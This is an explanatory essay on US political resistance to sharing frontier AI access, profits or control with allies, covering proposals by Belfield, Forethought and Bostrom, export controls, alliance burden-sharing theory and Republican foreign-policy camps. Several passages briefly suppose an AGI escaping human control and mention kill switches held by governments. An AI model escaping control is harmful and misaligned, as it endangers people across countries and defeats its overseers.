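# US domestic political resistance to sharing frontier AI control or gains with allies

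## What allies might be given, and who in Washington decides

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Three American-owned developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, lead the field. Many people expect their models to develop into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Countries such as Britain, Japan and Canada depend on the United States for their defence and much of their technology. If an American company or agency builds AGI, what could these allies receive, and who in the United States could stop it?

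The US has some reasons to offer allies a share. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that American firms design the leading AI chips and run the data centres that use them, but companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan dominate the steps in between. Allies could also help pay for a leading project, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. And a rival such as China might fear a joint project less, because no single leader could easily use it for a surprise attack. Belfield concedes that Washington may still prefer to keep everything for itself, even if that costs more.

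### Access, gains and control

Sharing access means letting an ally use or test a model while the United States or its companies still own it and make the decisions. Britain already has a modest form of this access through its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced American models for dangerous capabilities, some of them before release. In late September 2026 the White House asked developers to stop handing over unreleased models. According to *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), an account of British and American reporting in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the administration's reason was that the developers are American, so the first safety checks should happen in America. By 11 October the administration had reversed itself, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s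 testing of AI models* (2026). Congress had no part in Britain's losing its early access or in its regaining it within weeks.

Sharing gains means giving an ally part of the profits, technology or security benefits that AI produces. A Canadian pension fund that collects dividends on stock in an American AI company, for example, has a share of the gains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) observes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that the stock market already allows a little of this, since Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta are public companies. An agreement between governments could go much further, for instance by reserving a fixed share of an AGI project's profits for allied treasuries.

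Sharing control means giving an ally a vote, a veto or another formal say over how AI is built or used. For example, a rule might bar an American AGI from going into service until Japan, Britain and several other governments agree. The obvious precedent, the wartime Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, is discouraging for allies. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists, but Belfield notes that Washington kept them out of the decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

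Access should be the easiest of these to defend at home. The model stays on American machines, the company can charge for it, and the government can cut off access the same day if something goes wrong. Gains are harder to defend, because money or know-how leaves the country and opponents can put a figure on the loss. They are also harder to take back, because a president who regrets selling shares to foreigners has to expropriate those shares. Control is harder still, because it lets a foreign government stop Americans from using something Americans built, possibly in a crisis. It is also worth little to the ally unless it binds the next president, so it tends to need a statute or a treaty, and each gives opponents another chance to block it.

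This ranking rests on incentives, and it has exceptions. Sharing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, counts as giving an ally "access", but anyone with a copy can run the model, and nobody can reliably recall the file. Many politicians would probably rather sell an ally a few non-voting shares than hand over the weights.

### What three proposals would ask of American politicians

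Belfield's version is a US-led allied public-private partnership. The United States and a group of democracies would buy advanced chips together, build a computing cluster with private firms and train frontier models on it. American politicians would have to accept a very large public bill, shared with the allies, and a duty to notify and consult the other governments. The United States would make the final decisions and host the cluster, and its national security community would be in charge of security. Allied users would access the finished model over the internet, or licensed bodies in allied countries would receive the weights and run the model themselves under monitoring. Allies would have no vote, but they could complain or withdraw from the partnership with their money.

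So far the deal is generous to Washington, but later, if the pilot went well, chipmakers would sell their best chips first, and perhaps eventually only, to the partnership, and American companies would merge their own frontier projects into it. Belfield acknowledges that this would be a large intervention in the market, and Congress may find it harder to accept than anything the allies get.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, would give allies much more control. Its model is Intelsat, the satellite consortium in which member countries held votes roughly in proportion to their investment. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the votes, and the other eight founders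 would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that refrain from training their own frontier models, and the remaining 23% would be for sale.

With 52% of the votes, Washington could settle ordinary business alone. Major decisions include which company gets the contract, what principles the AI must follow, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, or six. The United States would therefore need five allies, and any four could block it. The allies could not overrule Washington, since everyone else together would hold less than half of the votes.

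Other terms besides the voting rule would also be difficult. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, including by American companies. Half of the computing would be located abroad. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and each founding country would hold a piece of the encrypted weights. Forethought says the switches and encryption are meant to guard against the United States seizing the project once AGI exists. A senator who voted for the plan would therefore be voting to let foreign leaders restrain the American government. Forethought presents the details as guesses, and chose the 52% share because it thought nothing less would be feasible.

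Under Bostrom's open global investment model, one or more American companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world would buy shares in them. This would need no new international body. A single foreign country might hold up to 20% or so, and Bostrom would let strategic rivals buy too. Different classes of share could carry one, ten or a thousand votes, so a company could sell a claim on profits with hardly any influence attached. The United States would keep its power to regulate the companies, stop a dangerous product and vet technical staff, and it would collect most of the corporate tax.

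In return, Washington would give up some of its current powers by promising not to nationalise an AGI company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom would like these promises written into laws and treaties, but thinks informal pledges are better than nothing. He also suggests placing some data centres abroad to make seizure harder. Of the three plans, this one is closest to present practice and would cost the Treasury the least. Its weakness is that a president or Congress would be most tempted to break the promises when they matter most, after an AGI company has become enormously rich and central to national security.

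### Where a deal can be stopped

An allied agreement could fail at any of five points:

- The president can decline to negotiate, or can withdraw from an informal arrangement that a predecessor made.
- The Commerce Department can require a licence before a model, or the chips to run it, reach a foreign user, and can then refuse the licence.
- Congress can withhold money or forbid a transfer by law, often through the yearly defence bill.
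- The Senate can reject a treaty, which needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting.
- Voters have no direct say on an agreement, but they can elect a president or a Congress that campaigned against it.

The companies have no formal veto, but they own the models and can sue and lobby, so they would also resist a plan that ends their independent work.

The president's position is stronger than the law alone would suggest. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that during 2026 the White House took control of who may use new frontier models, and when, without explicit authority from Congress. The framework behind the system remained secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) says it is unknown whether the framework bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the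 Center's article, and the Center is a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration, so the two pieces represent one critic's view. Still, the secrecy matters to any ally trying to work out what it may ask for.

A president could also choose a purely national project. The Defense Production Act allows the executive to make companies accept contracts for national defence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the government might use the act to take control of AGI development, but notes that the feasibility of this is disputed. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give an expert board legal authority over such a project's key decisions. A board with foreign members would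 probably need at least as much authority from Congress.

Commerce's power comes from export controls, rules that require a government licence before a technology goes to a foreign country or person. The phrase "or person" matters, because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in California can count as an export. The department applied these controls to AI models, and to access to them, for the first time in June 2026, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as unprecedented. (A separate set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations or ITAR, covers military technology.)

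Whether the law reaches that far is unsettled. Someone who uses a model over the internet sees its answers but never the weights or the code. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release of the technology. If it is not a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States. The department would probably reply that use alone can leak what the controls protect, because someone can put a huge number of questions to a model and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The dispute is mostly about this kind of access. Sending a copy of the weights to London or Tokyo looks much more like an ordinary export, so the government has a stronger legal case for controlling it.

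Export rules can also favour allies. President Biden's "AI diffusion rule" covered advanced chips and the storage of model weights, and placed almost no restrictions on a small group of close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration signalled that it would repeal the rule before it was due to take effect in May 2025, so an exception granted by one administration can disappear under the next. The Commerce Department also does not always write the export rules it issues. Its export control bureau restricted remote access to advanced chips in November 2026, but the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An ally that had persuaded the Commerce Secretary might therefore not have influenced the rule.

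Foreign shareholders also face review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which checks foreign purchases for security risks. Bostrom explains that CFIUS can block a foreign bid for control, and sometimes a sizeable minority stake, or allow the purchase if the buyer accepts limits on voting rights and access to information. The 20% holdings he describes would have to pass this review or be exempted from it.

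The most important bill in Congress for an allied AGI agreement is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defence policy. Lawmakers treat it as a bill that must pass, so they attach other measures to it, many about technology, that might never get a vote alone. A few well-placed members could add a provision that permits or bans sharing, and the president would have to veto the whole bill to remove it. Congress would also have to appropriate the American share of the funding for Belfield's partnership.

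### Why the evidence is indirect

No bill or treaty that would give allies a share in an American AGI project appears to have reached Congress by early December 2026, though an obscure bill or unpublished draft may exist. The closest of the better-known proposals is a bill from Senators Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, and Pete Ricketts, a Republican, which Reuters reported before its introduction. It would create a $500 million fund to help allied governments buy American technology, so allies would take part as customers. The leading bipartisan bill in the House would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

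Congress has held no recorded vote on sharing control of frontier AI, or the gains from it, with allies, so any estimate of how strong the resistance would be has to rely on related cases. Political arguments and foreign-policy doctrines show what opponents would say, although most of them concern troops, trade and defence budgets. The government's conduct over frontier models in 2026 is more relevant, but it involves access, under a single president. Bills and votes put lawmakers on the record, mostly about chips and sales. The Senate's treaty history bears on control, but those treaties dealt with other matters in different political times. Case studies, such as the AUKUS pact with Australia and Britain or Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel, show the terms on which Washington has made exceptions. Opinion polls are the only direct measure of voters' views, but few respondents can have a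 settled view of an agreement that nobody has presented to them.

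## The argument that allies have not earned a share

America First, the view associated with Donald Trump, holds that foreign commitments must bring direct and visible benefit to Americans. When its supporters turn to frontier AI, they can argue against giving allies a share in a few steps:

- Americans paid for the technology and carry its risks.
- Allies spend too little on their own defence and rely on American forces to make up the difference.
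- Allies regulate and tax the American companies that build AI.
- Therefore, allies have no claim on the technology beyond what they buy.

No leading politician seems to have made the whole argument in one place. The complaints about regulation come from speeches on technology, and the complaint about defence comes from the much older quarrel over burden-sharing, or how much allies should pay or do in return for what the United States provides. Someone who accepts the whole argument could still be happy to sell allies a great deal of AI, because the argument is only against giving them profits or votes they have not earned.

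### What Vance and Trump have said

Vice President JD Vance made the technology complaint at a summit in Paris in February 2025. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he told the assembled governments that the United States had every component of AI, from chip design to applications, and would make sure that the most powerful systems were American-built. He said America did not want to go it alone, but he made lighter regulation a condition of working together. He complained about the European Union's rules on online content and privacy, and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies, as he had heard some were considering. He offered to help countries expand their own use of AI, but did not mention a share of the profits or a say in decisions.

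The White House took a similar line in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. The administration offered American hardware, models and software to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". Its warning about free-riding on American innovation and investment referred to adversaries. Allies appear in the plan mainly as buyers. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) criticised the plan for treating the rest of the world as a market that either America or China will supply.

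Trump came closest to answering an actual request in June 2026, when Marc Caputo of Axios (2026) told him that France wanted the United States to share more on AI. "The problem we have is that we are leading everybody by a lot," Trump replied. Caputo asked whether power shared was power lost. Trump said "Yeah but here's the problem" and turned to Europe's weakness. He had heard, perhaps wrongly, that the top European AI company ranked 187th, and he criticised Britain for leaving North Sea oil in the ground. He never quite refused the French request, but he seems to have meant that Europeans had fallen behind through their own choices, so America was not responsible for fixing their lack of good AI.

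Trump told reporters that AI might become almost "a partnership with the American public" (CEOInterviews, *Donald Trump on AI companies*, 2026). He wanted Americans to benefit from the companies' success, partly so that they would like AI better. If voters come to expect a dividend from AI, a politician who proposes paying part of it to foreign governments will find it harder to win support.

None of these statements mentions allied defence budgets, and some of the premises are weaker than they sound. The claim that Americans paid is mostly true, but the money came largely from companies and their investors, and foreigners can already buy shares in firms such as Alphabet. Vance himself expected only somewhat more than half of the world's AI spending in 2028 to go to the United States, and the rest includes China's share. An America First politician could answer that the investment happened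 in America because of American policy, and Vance did credit the country's light regulation.

The regulatory complaint is mainly about the European Union, so it gives little reason to refuse Japan a share. It overlaps with a dispute about digital taxes, over which Washington has threatened tariffs. European officials don't accept that they owe America concessions on their laws. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said in July 2026 that the bloc's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to an Axios article that Ya Libnan reposted as *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

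Published arguments like these are good evidence of the reasons politicians give and expect their supporters to like, but they don't reliably predict how anyone will vote. Vance was addressing foreign governments whose rules he wanted to change, so he had a motive to sound tougher than he was. A senator might repeat the argument and still vote for a deal that brought an allied chip factory to her state. All of these statements also come from one administration, which has already changed its position once on British access to unreleased models.

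### Why small allies pay less

The defence complaint relates to a well-known economic theory from Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), who tried to explain in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* why large members carry more than their share of an alliance's costs. As Zeckhauser recalls in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, the United States was paying far more than its share of NATO's costs in the mid-1960s, although the Soviet Union threatened it less than it threatened the Europeans.

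They explain this by treating defence as a public good. Once an alliance deters an attacker, every member is safer, protecting one more member costs little, and the alliance can't easily withhold protection from a member that didn't pay. Each government knows this when it sets its defence budget.

Olson and Zeckhauser illustrate the result with two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. People in both countries have the same incomes and tastes, but Big Atlantis has twice as many people. Each additional unit of defence costs *c*. Big Atlantis keeps buying until another unit is worth *c* to it. Little Atlantis enjoys the same protection, but with half as many people it values another unit at only *c*/2, so it buys nothing. Together, the two countries value another unit at 1.5*c*, which is more than it costs. The alliance therefore has too little defence, and its larger member pays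 for all of it. In a more realistic version, where military spending leaves less for other things people want, Little Atlantis pays something, but less than its proportional share.

The figures for NATO in 1964 fit the theory reasonably well. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across 14 members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Portugal was poor and small but spent 7.7%. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, and the theory predicts that a country will spend more when it gets a private benefit.

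A more convincing piece of evidence comes from NATO's shared pipelines and depots. Members had negotiated a fixed percentage for each country, so a government that wanted another $100 million of pipelines paid only its own slice of the bill. Under this rule the pattern reversed, and smaller countries tended to spend a larger part of their income than big ones. In the 1960 figures the United States had about 63% of the members' combined income and 74% of their military budgets, but paid only 37% of the infrastructure costs. (Olson and Zeckhauser note that this isn't a perfectly clean comparison, because the pipelines were in Europe and the host countries eventually owned them.)

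The theory supports American politicians who complain that the United States overpays. Small allies underpay because of their position, and a more moral country in the same position would do much the same. The United States overpays because it wants the defence. But Olson and Zeckhauser thought that lecturing allies about fair shares would be divisive and would probably harm American interests in the long run. They preferred changing the incentives, for example by splitting more costs as NATO had split the pipelines.

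According to a review on the international relations site E-IR, later critics have also questioned whether the biggest spender in an alliance is a victim at all. It gains influence over the other members, its arms industry gets the orders, and it can use its forces for purposes unrelated to the alliance.

### The 2025 spending pledge

Allied governments can now answer the charge that they underspend by pointing to NATO's *The Hague Summit Declaration* (2025), in which members promised to spend 5% of GDP a year on defence and security by 2035. The benchmark set in 2014 was 2%. At least 3.5% must go to core defence, and the other 1.5% can go to areas such as protecting infrastructure and supporting innovation. Total NATO spending would have to rise by $912 billion, to $2.36 trillion, within a decade, according to Janes' *NATO leaders agree to invest 5% of GDP on defence and security* (2025).

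A sceptical senator could point out that allies have until 2035 to meet this pledge. Agence Europe's *Allies commit to spending 5% of their GDP on defence by 2035* reports that members must submit annual plans showing a credible path to the target, but will also review the target in 2029. The pledge also doesn't cover Japan, South Korea or Australia, which are outside NATO, though Australia can point to its payments to American shipyards under the AUKUS pact. And allies' spending on weapons such as tanks does not help pay for data centres.

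The pledge may also quiet the complaint less than allies hope. In 1964, 12 of the 14 NATO members in Olson and Zeckhauser's table spent more than 3.5% of national product on defence, and Americans were already complaining about their allies. Americans seem to object to the gap between what their country does and what its allies do, which can persist at any level of spending.

NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that the members would never have agreed to 5% without pressure from Trump. Rutte had reasons to flatter the president, but if he is right, pressure worked better than Olson and Zeckhauser expected. They had argued that once a large country signs a treaty, it loses its best bargaining weapon, because it can no longer credibly threaten to leave a small ally undefended. Trump may have made that threat credible again. Russia's war in Ukraine is another explanation, and it fits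 their theory well, since they allowed that very frightened countries might keep spending whatever their allies do. Whatever the cause, politicians who favour pressing allies can now cite the 5% agreement as a success when they discuss AI.

### Can an ally free-ride on AI?

The answer depends on which benefit of AI the ally wants. A company can refuse to give a foreign customer access to a model, and the government can order it to cut off access, as Washington showed in June 2026 when it restricted foreign access to some models. Serving each additional user also takes chips and power. Access is therefore much more like electricity than like deterrence. An ally that doesn't pay gets no access, so Olson and Zeckhauser's mechanism doesn't apply.

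Charging allies for access helps the America First argument in one way, because the United States then owes them nothing further. But it also removes the grievance, since nobody can accuse Canada of free-riding on a service it pays for at the listed price. Withholding access also has a downside. The administration wrote in the Action Plan that failing to meet foreign demand would be an "unforced error" that sent countries to America's rivals. This is a weaker version of the NATO problem, where abandoning an ally strengthens the enemy.

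Protection from an AI catastrophe, by contrast, fits the theory almost perfectly. Suppose that an American project spends heavily to make sure that its AGI cannot escape human control, and succeeds. People in Osaka are then as safe from that system as people in Ohio, whether or not Japan contributed. No one can withhold this benefit from Japan, and protecting the Japanese adds no expense. The theory therefore predicts that allies will leave most of the safety work to the United States, and that the world will end up with too little of it.

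The obvious way for American politicians to get allies to pay for safety is the one that worked for NATO's pipelines, where each member agreed to cover a fixed percentage of the group's spending. Suppose another $1 billion of safety work is worth $200 million to an ally. The ally won't fund all of it alone, but if it has agreed to cover 5% of whatever the group spends, it pays $50 million and should be glad to. But the members have to agree on how much to spend, and on what, which gives the ally some say over an American project. Pressing allies to pay their share of safety could therefore lead towards the shared control that most America First politicians would want to avoid.

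The possibility of catastrophe also undermines the claim that Americans bear the risks. American companies lose the money if a project fails, but an AGI that escaped control could kill Canadians as easily as Americans, and Canada has no vote on whether to build it. That looks like a reason to give allies some say, however little they have paid. Defenders of the American position can answer that a US lead over China protects allies from something worse, so allies get a net benefit for free. Whether that protection outweighs the risk to allies depends on how dangerous AGI is and how much safer it would be in American hands, which Olson and Zeckhauser's theory can't settle.

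One footnote in their article bears more directly on control. They observe that a country can carry part of its burden by giving up influence, while another supplies more forces in return for a larger say. On this view, an ally that follows American decisions about AI, including decisions it dislikes, has contributed something. That contribution is hard to quantify, so it is unlikely to impress an opponent who measures contributions in dollars.

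### What a 5% contribution is worth

People who argue that allies have not earned a share usually assume that contributions come in money. That assumption affects how large a share an ally would get. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AGI project costs $500 billion and produces a system worth $2 trillion, for a profit of $1.5 trillion. If an ally contributes 5% of the cost and profits are split in proportion to money contributed, it gets back its $25 billion plus $75 billion in profit.

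Suppose instead that the United States pays the whole bill, and the ally's companies supply a chipmaking machine at cost. Without the machine, the Americans would have to develop a substitute, which would add $100 billion to the cost, and the delay would lower the value of the finished system by $200 billion. The profit would fall from $1,500 billion to $1,200 billion, so the ally's cooperation is worth up to $300 billion to the project. If the two sides split that evenly, the ally gets $150 billion, twice what the money would have earned it.

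If no substitute is possible at any price, neither side can make a profit without the other. An even split would then give the ally $750 billion.

| Basis of the ally's claim | Amount the two sides divide | Ally's profit |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5% of the money | $1,500 billion | $75 billion |
| Supplies with a costly substitute, split evenly | $300 billion | $150 billion |
| Supplies with no substitute, split evenly | $1,500 billion | $750 billion |

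The even split is only a convention, and a tougher negotiator would get more. The ally's share depends mostly on how hard its supplies are to replace. If the substitute cost only $50 billion more and caused no delay, an even split would give the ally $25 billion, much less than the claim based on money.

Real allies do have supplies of this kind. Vance said in Paris that America possessed every component of AI, but the only part of the chip industry he named was design. The administration was more candid in its Action Plan five months later, acknowledging that "America and its close allies" hold near-monopolies on many parts of chipmaking. This fits Belfield's account of the supply chain.

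The obvious American response is that these companies get paid. A Dutch toolmaker that sells its machine at the market price has no more claim on AGI than an oven maker has on a bakery. I think this is a strong reply about the sales themselves, but a weaker one about the export controls that allied governments have adopted at Washington's request. These governments restrict their own companies' sales of major chipmaking systems to adversaries, and the administration wants them to restrict components as well. Allied firms lose sales as a result, and the price of a machine sold in America doesn't compensate them, so an ally could reasonably describe the lost sales as an unpaid contribution.

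Turning that contribution into a share is harder. An allied government would have to be willing to stop its companies from selling to the United States, their best customer, and the United States could retaliate. The administration already proposes tariffs against allies that sell adversaries what the United States withholds, along with a rule that extends American export controls to some foreign-made goods. It also wants to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States, and each new American factory makes the substitute in the example cheaper. Allies that want to use their chip industries as leverage would therefore do better to bargain soon.

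The public order of events suggests that several European governments offered the United States help with supplies before settling what they would get for it, though they may have won something in private. According to an article that Ya Libnan reposted, they and the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains and critical minerals, in late June 2026, while the White House was still restricting their access to frontier models.

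Allies can offer other things, though the United States would find most of them easier to replace. The best is probably energy, which an ally with spare power and land could supply. Trump told Axios that the AI industry needs twice as much electricity as the whole country produces, but he says the companies can build their own power plants. Talent is harder for a government to bargain with, because researchers can accept an American salary and move. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain, but Google owns it. Public bodies in allied countries also hold large datasets, such as hospital records, that they could refuse to share. That might matter a lot for medical uses of AI, but it would be unlikely to stop anyone from building AGI.

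The Manhattan Project is also a worrying precedent for allied negotiators. Once the Americans had what they needed from Britain and Canada, the two allies had little they could threaten to take back. An ally that wants a share in return for its supplies should probably get the terms in writing before delivering.

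## How restrainers, prioritizers and primacists view allies and technology

Almost every prominent Republican thinks allies should spend more on their own defence, but Republicans disagree about how the United States should treat an ally that does. For AI, this disagreement matters more than the shared complaint about spending. One senator may call Germany a laggard because he wants to leave NATO, and another because she wants Germany to be a stronger member. The second senator has far more reason to let German forces use American AI.

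Shortly after the November 2022 midterm elections, Majda Ruge and Jeremy Shapiro of the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, sorted Republican foreign-policy figures into three "tribes" in *Polarised power*. Restrainers want fewer US military commitments abroad. Prioritizers want the United States to concentrate on China, with allies taking responsibility for other regions. Primacists want the United States to keep leading in every major region, through alliances.

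### The three Republican camps

The best-known restrainers in Congress are Senators Rand Paul and Mike Lee, who want to disentangle the United States from its alliances, including NATO. Ruge and Shapiro also count the Trump advisers Steve Bannon and Richard Grenell as restrainers, and mention JD Vance, then a newly elected senator, who had contrasted aid for Ukraine with neglect of the southern border. They summarize the restrainers' view of allies as "freeloaders", and their attitude toward Europeans who want to manage without America as "Go with God".

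Restrainers were a minority in 2022. In May of that year, 11 Republican senators and 57 representatives voted against a $40 billion aid package for Ukraine. That count overstates restrainers' strength, because the 11 senators included Josh Hawley, a prioritizer. If all 100 senators vote on a treaty, it takes 34 to defeat it, so restrainers would need many other senators' votes to stop an AI treaty.

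Hawley and Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, are the leading prioritizers. They agree with restrainers that American resources are limited, but they think China requires an effort on the scale of the one against the Soviet Union. A missile battery in Poland cannot defend Taiwan, so prioritizers see an ally as a potential asset if it takes over work that would otherwise distract American forces from Asia. They see international institutions mostly as a nuisance that limits American freedom of action.

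Primacists such as Nikki Haley, Mike Pompeo, John Bolton and Mike Pence don't accept that the United States lacks the resources to lead everywhere. They also want allies to contribute more, but under American leadership, and they see international institutions as useful tools for exercising it. Primacists were still the dominant group among congressional Republicans when ECFR published *The Trumpist Manifesto*, an account of the struggle over foreign policy for a second Trump term. But Trump controlled the party, and the camps were competing to influence him.

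All three camps supported tariffs, bringing industry home and controlling technology exports to China. An ally that restricts its own sales to China therefore has something to offer Republicans in any camp, but allies that want chip factories or AI research moved to their territory will struggle to win support from any of them.

### What each camp would probably share

Most of the positions below are inferences from what each camp thinks about allies in general. Ruge and Shapiro wrote just before ChatGPT's release and did not discuss access to AI models. No leading figure in any camp seems to have set out a personal position on allied access during 2026, even after the government barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models in June. The American Conservative, a magazine sympathetic to restraint, covered that decision in a short news item, Day (2026), *White House Bars Foreign Nationals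 From Anthropic's 'Mythos' AI*.

| Camp | Access | Gains | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrainers | Sell to allies as ordinary customers (inferred, though Vance offered something similar in Paris) | Oppose (inferred) | Oppose (inferred) |
| Prioritizers | Reward allies that do more and restrict exports to China (stated in official strategy) | Joint arms production (stated); AI profits only in return for help against China (inferred) | Oppose votes and vetoes (inferred) |
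| Primacists | Offer widely, to keep allies on American systems (inferred) | Accept if it strengthens the alliance (inferred) | Consult allies but keep the final decision (inferred) |

Restrainers are the hardest to predict. Those who think allies are freeloaders won't want to give them anything. But restrainers also want to bring American troops home, and an ally with excellent AI for its drones and cyberdefences needs fewer of those troops. Some restrainers might therefore prefer to sell an ally a copy of a model's weights and let it look after itself, rather than run a joint project that would tie the two countries together for decades. They dislike NATO for the same reason.

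A prioritizer would judge each ally by how much it helps counter China. Japan, which sits next to the likely battlefield, and the Netherlands, which makes chipmaking machines that China wants, would rank high. A small European country with neither advantage would rank lower, however loyal it had been. Access would also be easy to lose, since the United States could withdraw it from an ally that resumed sales to China.

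Primacists are the most promising camp for allies because sharing AI can increase American influence over the countries that rely on it, though some allies won't like that reason. If French banks, hospitals and armed forces all run on American models, a French government will find it harder to defy Washington. Belfield's partnership would suit primacists because allies would pay and Washington would consult them, while Americans kept the final decision. Forethought's plan would otherwise appeal to primacists, but they would object to the rule that lets any four of the eight allied founders block a deployment.

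The camps therefore disagree mostly about access and which allies deserve it. None has an obvious reason to want allies to have a veto. A change in the dominant camp might help Britain or Japan get better models, but probably wouldn't give them a vote on how frontier AI is controlled.

### What the administration promised allies in its strategies

Two documents from Trump's second administration show how the camps' ideas mix in practice. The more important passage for AI is in the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), which offers help to countries that take more responsibility for security in their neighbourhoods and align their export controls with America's. That help could "potentially" include better commercial treatment, defence procurement and technology sharing.

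This is a prioritizer's bargain, and the closest any camp has come to an official policy on sharing. The administration doesn't name the technologies, explain how much an ally must do or commit to delivering anything. An ally that has to spend another 1.5% of GDP on defence would want clearer terms.

Other passages fit other camps. Restrainers would approve of the "predisposition to non-interventionism" and of the statement that the days of America propping up the world order "like Atlas" are over. The White House also calls global domination an ill-fated concept, which sounds like an attack on primacists. But primacists would agree with its desire for American technology and standards, particularly in AI, to "drive the world forward", and with its argument that American economic and technological preeminence is the surest way to prevent a major war. The White House would use high-tech cooperation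 to induce undecided countries to side with America, and it counts the Gulf states' support for American AI in May 2025 as a success.

The passages on sovereignty are the most relevant to sharing control of AI. The administration promises to stop transnational and international organisations from eroding American sovereignty, and to "chart our own course in the world". It had matters such as censorship, lobbying and migration in mind, not AGI, but an opponent of an international AGI project could use almost the same words against a body that lets foreign governments stop an American deployment. The White House also cites Alexander Hamilton's view that the country must never depend on an outside power for core components of its defence or economy. Someone who takes that literally would reject Forethought's proposal to put half of the project's computing abroad.

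The Pentagon applied the same bargain to military cooperation in January 2026. Its *2026 National Defense Strategy* promises to prioritise arms sales, joint defence production and intelligence-sharing with "model allies", countries that spend enough and visibly do more against threats in their own regions. Israel is the main example. The strategy mentions AI only as something that could help American factories produce weapons, and does not offer to share AI models.

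A model ally might still get some access through intelligence-sharing. If American agencies come to rely on frontier models to interpret satellite images and intercepted messages, a partner without comparable models will have trouble using the material or checking the conclusions. An ally could make this argument, but the Pentagon has not promised to accept it.

Critics doubt whether the incentives are real. The American Security Project, a think tank, complains that the Pentagon repeatedly promises to "incentivize and enable" allies, but that the incentives have not been evident. An expert at the Stimson Center, another think tank, warns that the Pentagon relies heavily on allies without specifying what happens if they spend too little, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports. If both criticisms are right, being a "model ally" makes little practical difference.

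### Colby's case for stronger allies

Colby was the principal author of the defence strategies of both Trump administrations, according to the United States Studies Centre's *What is in Trump's new National Defense Strategy*. His testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (Colby 2026, *Statement of The Honorable Elbridge Colby, Under Secretary of War for Policy*) describes a middle course between isolationism and using force for overly expansive ends. He argues that American forces can't do everything everywhere, so wealthy European allies should take the lead in Europe's conventional defence and South Korea should do the same against North Korea. Japan and Australia, he says, should do their part in containing aggression in the Pacific.

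Colby is more sympathetic to allies than the word "freeloaders" suggests. Many of them "functionally demilitarized", but he puts part of the blame on American permissiveness and perhaps hubris. They are rich, so they could become militarily strong quite quickly, and he told the senators that this was already happening. He is more critical of the ideas that he thinks made them weak. At a NATO meeting in February 2026, he criticised the alliance's post-Cold War "liberal internationalist mindset", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elbridge Colby calls for 'NATO 3.0' at defense summit*.

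How much AI Colby would share with allies may depend on whether he thinks it more closely resembles conventional arms or nuclear weapons. He discussed both at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, the day after his testimony, in an event transcribed as *A Conversation With Elbridge Colby*. He wanted allies to buy American arms, but accepted that they would make a substantial part of their own. He was much stricter about nuclear weapons. He welcomed a larger European role in NATO's deterrence, to which Britain and France already contribute, but said that Washington would at a minimum "strenuously oppose" a German, Polish or Scandinavian bomb.

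Colby was not discussing AI. But if prioritizers come to see AGI as a better kind of fighter jet, they will have good reasons to sell it to Poland. If they see it as more like nuclear weapons, they will offer Poland protection, and perhaps a role in planning, but try to stop Poland from having its own AGI. The bargain in the National Security Strategy gives little guidance on which category AGI belongs in, and prioritizers could change their minds about this quickly, for example after an AI-run cyberattack.

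### Democrats who trust allies and Democrats who distrust companies

ECFR's *Brace yourself*, written before the 2024 election, identifies three foreign-policy tribes in each party. The two parties largely agreed about rivalry with China, protecting domestic manufacturing and access to strategic technologies, but disagreed about relations with allies. A Democratic president would therefore probably be more polite to allies than a Republican and consult them more, but might be no more willing to send them factories or profits.

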